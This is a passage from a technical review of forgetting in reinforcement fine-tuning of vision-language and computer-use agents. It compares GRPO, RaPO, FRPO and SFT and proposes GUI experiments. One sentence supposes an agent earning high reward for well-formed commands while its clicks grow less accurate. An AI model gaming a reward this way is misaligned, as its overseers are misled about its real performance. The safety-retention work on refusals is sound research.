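GRPO forgets much less than SFT when the classes change, but it still loses 20 points on ImageNet-R. When only the style changes, neither method forgets much. On Pascal they reach the same final score, and GRPO forgets slightly more, though the difference is well within the variation between runs. GRPO's final score on Pascal is 4.5 points below that of joint training on all four styles. As *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) points out, low forgetting alone doesn't mean that training in stages matches joint training.

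Part of the loss on new classes may come from the test prompt, which lists every class introduced so far. On ImageNet-R, the model chooses among 20 names after the first stage and 200 at the end. But GRPO reached 91.5% when trained on all 200 classes together, so the longer list can't explain most of the loss.

The list of class names may also contribute to the forgetting. In later stages it includes the old names, but all the training images show new classes, so the model is never rewarded for giving an old name and can learn to ignore the old names. When only the style changes, every stage rewards the same names, so the model keeps practicing its earlier answers. The device stream is closer to this second case because the agent follows similar instructions on screens that look different, which may be one reason RFT forgot so little there.

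### Rewarding answers that change the model least

RaPO builds on the observation that two correct rollouts for the same image can differ greatly in how far they drift from the previous stage's model. Lou and colleagues tested whether this drift affects forgetting by changing the reward in groups where every rollout was correct. Rewarding only the rollouts with below-average drift reduced forgetting, and rewarding only those with above-average drift increased it. The test shows that pushing a model toward its old behaviour limits forgetting. It doesn't show that these groups caused the forgetting seen with ordinary GRPO, which gets no reward signal from a group when every rollout is correct.

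RaPO turns this into a retention reward. For an answer $y$ with $m$ tokens,

$$D(y)=\max\left(\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{prev}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\ 0\right)$$

$$R(y)=R_{\mathrm{task}}(y)+0.5\,e^{-20D(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{prev}}$ is the model from the previous stage. An answer with a drift of 0.01 earns a bonus of 0.41, while one with a drift of 0.10 earns only 0.07. In classification, a correct, properly formatted answer earns a task reward of 2 and a wrong one earns 1, so the bonus can't make the wrong answer score higher. Without the cut-off at zero, the model could earn more by giving answers that it now finds less likely than the previous model did.

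Lou and colleagues argue that this bonus differs fundamentally from a KL penalty because it can rank equally correct answers. But a KL penalty can also be written as a deduction from each answer's reward, proportional to the same log ratio, so it can rank them too. The more important difference may be strength. Near zero drift, the bonus falls at a rate of 10 per nat, whereas the GUI studies use KL weights of 0.01 to 0.04. Removing the ordinary KL penalty from GRPO raised forgetting on ImageNet-R only from 20.0 to 22.9 points.

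RaPO's other component, cross-task advantage normalisation, changes the number by which GRPO divides its advantages. GRPO uses the spread of the current rewards, which shrinks near the end of a stage, when most answers earn similar rewards. RaPO divides by a running average that carries over between stages:

$$\hat\sigma\leftarrow0.999\,\hat\sigma+0.001\,\sigma_{\mathrm{batch}}$$

This average moves very slowly. An ImageNet-R stage has 100 images, which the model sees twice. Even with one update per image, the average would keep 82% of its old value at the end of the stage, so the method comes close to dividing by a constant. Alone, the method cut forgetting from 20.0 to 13.2 points. The retention reward alone cut it to 8.4, and the two together cut it to 4.7.

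Lou and colleagues also compared reference models. Forgetting was 4.7 points when the reference was the previous stage's model, 7.2 when it was the model from the first stage, and 9.4 when it was the original base model. Resetting the reference each time therefore worked best over ten large stages, but the experiment doesn't rule out a gradual loss over many small updates.

Reinforcement fine-tuning may cause more forgetting in agents that output a box directly, without written reasoning. On COCO, GRPO's forgetting nearly doubled, from 6.7 to 13.1 points, when the model had to answer without reasoning first. RaPO's forgetting rose less, from 1.4 to 2.5 points.

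### Preparing a model for later fine-tuning

RaPO protects old skills while the model learns new ones. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) instead try to make skills more durable before a model is released, because its developer can't control how others will fine-tune it.

One study first used GRPO to train Mistral and Qwen2.5 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones helpfully. It then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at several learning rates. Safety and helpfulness scores fell as the models drifted from their safety-trained versions. Helpfulness nearly collapsed at a KL divergence of about 0.3 per token. Larger models kept higher scores.

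These losses show that learning a skill through RFT doesn't protect it from later training, but they aren't evidence that RFT itself causes forgetting, because the later fine-tuning in most of the experiments was SFT. An agent that learned to use one interface through RFT could lose that ability if the next update used SFT.

Their method, FRPO, changes the first round of training. It maximises the reward that would remain after the worst change within a limited distance:

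$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{Q:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|\pi)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[r(y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $Q$ is any model that later fine-tuning might produce, and $\rho$ is the largest average drift the developer wants to prepare for. Solving the inner problem replaces the usual average reward with

$$-\lambda\,\ln\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[e^{-r(y)/\lambda}\right]$$

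A smaller $\lambda$ gives more weight to bad answers. Suppose one model always gets a reward of 0.8, while another gets 1 on 85% of its attempts and 0 on the rest. The second model has the higher average reward, 0.85, but at $\lambda=0.2$ its FRPO score is 0.37, compared with 0.8 for the first. Its score is lower because a modest drift could make its failures much more common. As $\lambda$ grows, the score approaches the average reward.

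In the clearest test of retention, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and then used SFT on 25,000 coding examples. Averaged over three fine-tuning runs, the results in percent were:

| First training | Mathematics before | Mathematics after | Coding after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0 | 42.3 | 62.5 |
| FRPO, λ = 10 | 73.0 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0 | 64.5 | 62.4 |
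| FRPO, λ = 0.1 | 71.6 | 54.6 | 61.7 |

The models learned coding about equally well, so learning less coding doesn't explain why FRPO retained more mathematics. The best value of $\lambda$ matched a rule derived from the theory, which sets $\lambda$ near the reward's standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{2\rho}$. In the safety experiments, FRPO preserved refusals better than GRPO after SFT on either general instructions or mathematics. It also preserved safety better when the later training used RL for helpfulness, though helpfulness improved slightly less.

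FRPO's limit on drift applies to the prompts used in the initial training. The developer of a computer-use agent would have to guess how far training on future screens will change the agent's behaviour on current ones.

### Narrow training and lost alternatives

RFT can also damage skills that its reward doesn't measure. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with RL only on reasoning problems, without a KL penalty. The model's score on LISA, which tests whether a model can mark the part of an image that an instruction describes, fell from 65.1 to 57.6. LISA is probably the closest of their nine benchmarks to grounding. The model's accuracy on photographs taken by blind people rose from 50.8% to 62.5%, so it didn't lose its vision in general.

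Replaying perception data during the RL run kept the LISA score at 65.2. Adding a KL penalty to the replay left the score almost unchanged, at 65.1, and lowered accuracy on a reasoning benchmark from 31.9% to 29.6%. Phan and colleagues' full method, which also shifts weight toward rewards that are still improving or unstable, reached 67.2 on LISA. They cite earlier work in which rewarding only the answer's format left models worse than before. An agent could similarly earn a high reward for well-formed commands while its clicks become less accurate.

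The narrowest case comes from *ReSI-Math* (2026), which trained Qwen3-VL-8B with RL on one mathematics problem at a time. When training returned to the first problem, the model's success on it rose from 11 to 16 out of 16 attempts. But its success on related problems it had already mastered fell from 64 to 23 out of 64, while its average across the full test fell by only 1.7 points. Retraining an agent on a single screen where it fails could cause a similar loss on related screens without much change in its overall accuracy.

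Forgetting also depends on the model family. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), Llama and Gemma models trained with RL on basic skills improved where they were weak but lost skills they had already mastered, while Qwen models largely avoided severe losses. Most studies of forgetting in computer-use agents use Qwen models, so their results may understate forgetting in other families.

These losses can occur without a change of task. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) studies models that stop solving problems they solved earlier in the same RL run. A rising average score can hide this if the model learns to solve more problems than it forgets.

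RFT can also remove alternative solutions while accuracy stays high. Phan and colleagues describe evidence that RL can raise the chance of success on one attempt while lowering the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. Suppose an agent can open the settings through either a gear icon or a menu, and it chooses the icon 60% of the time and the menu 40% of the time. After more RL, it chooses the icon 99.9% of the time.

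If a redesign then disabled the gear without changing the agent's preferences, the earlier agent would use the menu at least once in 98% of groups of eight rollouts. The later agent would do so in fewer than 1% of groups, leaving GRPO almost nothing to learn from. Both agents would have had perfect accuracy in a test on the old screen.

### Comparing methods at equal accuracy

Some of RFT's apparent advantage over SFT disappears when SFT is better tuned, as Joshi and colleagues found on general knowledge. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with SFT on chemistry, tool use and bar exam questions in turn, and it learned each task without catastrophically forgetting the earlier ones.

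On-policy training needs careful tuning too. When Joshi and colleagues chose the settings for self-distillation by chemistry score alone, it gained about one more point in chemistry but lost another 3.2 points on earlier abilities. Choosing SFT's settings the same way lowered its score on earlier abilities by 7.1 points.

The source of the demonstrations can also change whether SFT or RL forgets less. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a Qwen3 and a Gemma 3 model with SFT on answers from a larger Qwen3 model. The SFT-trained Qwen3 model scored higher than the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a science test outside its training data, while the Gemma model forgot much more broadly. This supports the view that unfamiliar demonstrations cause much of the forgetting in SFT.

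*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) argues that SFT tends to overwrite skills learned through RL because SFT makes larger parameter updates. It suggests that the result might reverse if RL made the larger updates. Repeating *CGL* with the SFT and RL learning rates swapped would test this on phone apps, provided both methods still learned the new tasks equally well.

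### Condition 1: the agent sometimes succeeds before training

If this condition matters, RFT should forget less when the agent already finds the new answer occasionally, because it then has to drift less to become accurate. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, RFT began to forget when the new skill was far from anything the model already did, and it forgot more than SFT when the model was represented by a single curve.

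A GUI test could move a button to places where the agent, before training, clicks correctly 50%, 10% or 1% of the time. Researchers would train a separate copy on each version with GRPO until it reached 90%, then measure its accuracy on a fixed set of older screens. That accuracy should drop more when the starting rate is lower. Copies that never reach 90% would count as failures to learn, since their low forgetting would mean little. Researchers could also train matching copies with SFT to see whether RFT's advantage shrinks as the starting rate falls.

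### Condition 2: several answers earn the full reward

RFT's advantage should be largest when the model can choose among many correct answers. In the digit experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, SFT's trade-off between learning and forgetting differed between two arbitrary sets of correct labels. When SFT used labels from an RL-trained model, its trade-off matched RL's. The choice among correct answers therefore mattered more than the training algorithm.

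Freedom to vary the output isn't enough to prevent forgetting, though. The model trained with GRPO forgot on ImageNet-R even though it could vary its reasoning. GRPO also kept a large advantage over SFT there, although only one class name was correct.

Researchers could test this on icons of 40 by 40 pixels by rewarding a click anywhere inside the icon in one run, and only in the central 4 by 4 pixels in another. This cuts the number of correct positions from 1,600 to 16. RFT's advantage over SFT trained on the exact centre should shrink in the second run. A smaller target is also harder to hit, so the two runs should use icons on which the agent starts with similar success rates.

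### Condition 3: similar screens don't need conflicting answers

The visual streams support this condition most strongly. GRPO training caused 20 points of forgetting on ImageNet-R, where each stage rewarded different names, but about one point or less when only the style changed.

Moving a command from one closed menu to another creates a true conflict, because the old and new versions look identical but require different clicks. No agent can reliably get both right without knowing the version. A button that visibly moves doesn't create this conflict, because the screenshot still shows where it is.

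Researchers could train an agent on one version of an app, then fine-tune separate copies of the agent on versions with a new colour scheme, a visibly moved button, or a command moved from one closed menu to another. Accuracy on the original version should fall least after training on the new colour scheme and most after training on the moved command. If adding the version number to every prompt prevents most of the loss in the moved-command case, the agent can retain both ways of finding the command when it can tell the versions apart.

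### Condition 4: drift on new screens tracks drift on old ones

A small change in behaviour on new screens limits forgetting only if behaviour on old screens also changes little. Drift on the new task predicted forgetting well in the digit experiment but less reliably in language models. In RaPO, favouring low-drift answers on new images preserved accuracy on old classes, which is further evidence of a link between drift on the new task and forgetting.

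A GUI test would need a few hundred old screenshots with their instructions. Researchers could train agents with SFT and GRPO at several learning rates, then measure each agent's KL divergence from its starting model on old and new screens. They should measure coordinate tokens separately, because long explanations could otherwise hide a change in where the agent clicks. The KL measurements need no correct answers, but a smaller labelled set would show whether drift on old screens lowers accuracy.

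If drift on new screens predicts drift on old ones for both GRPO and SFT, a developer could monitor forgetting without keeping old data. If it does so only for GRPO, a drift limit chosen for one method would be unsafe for the other.
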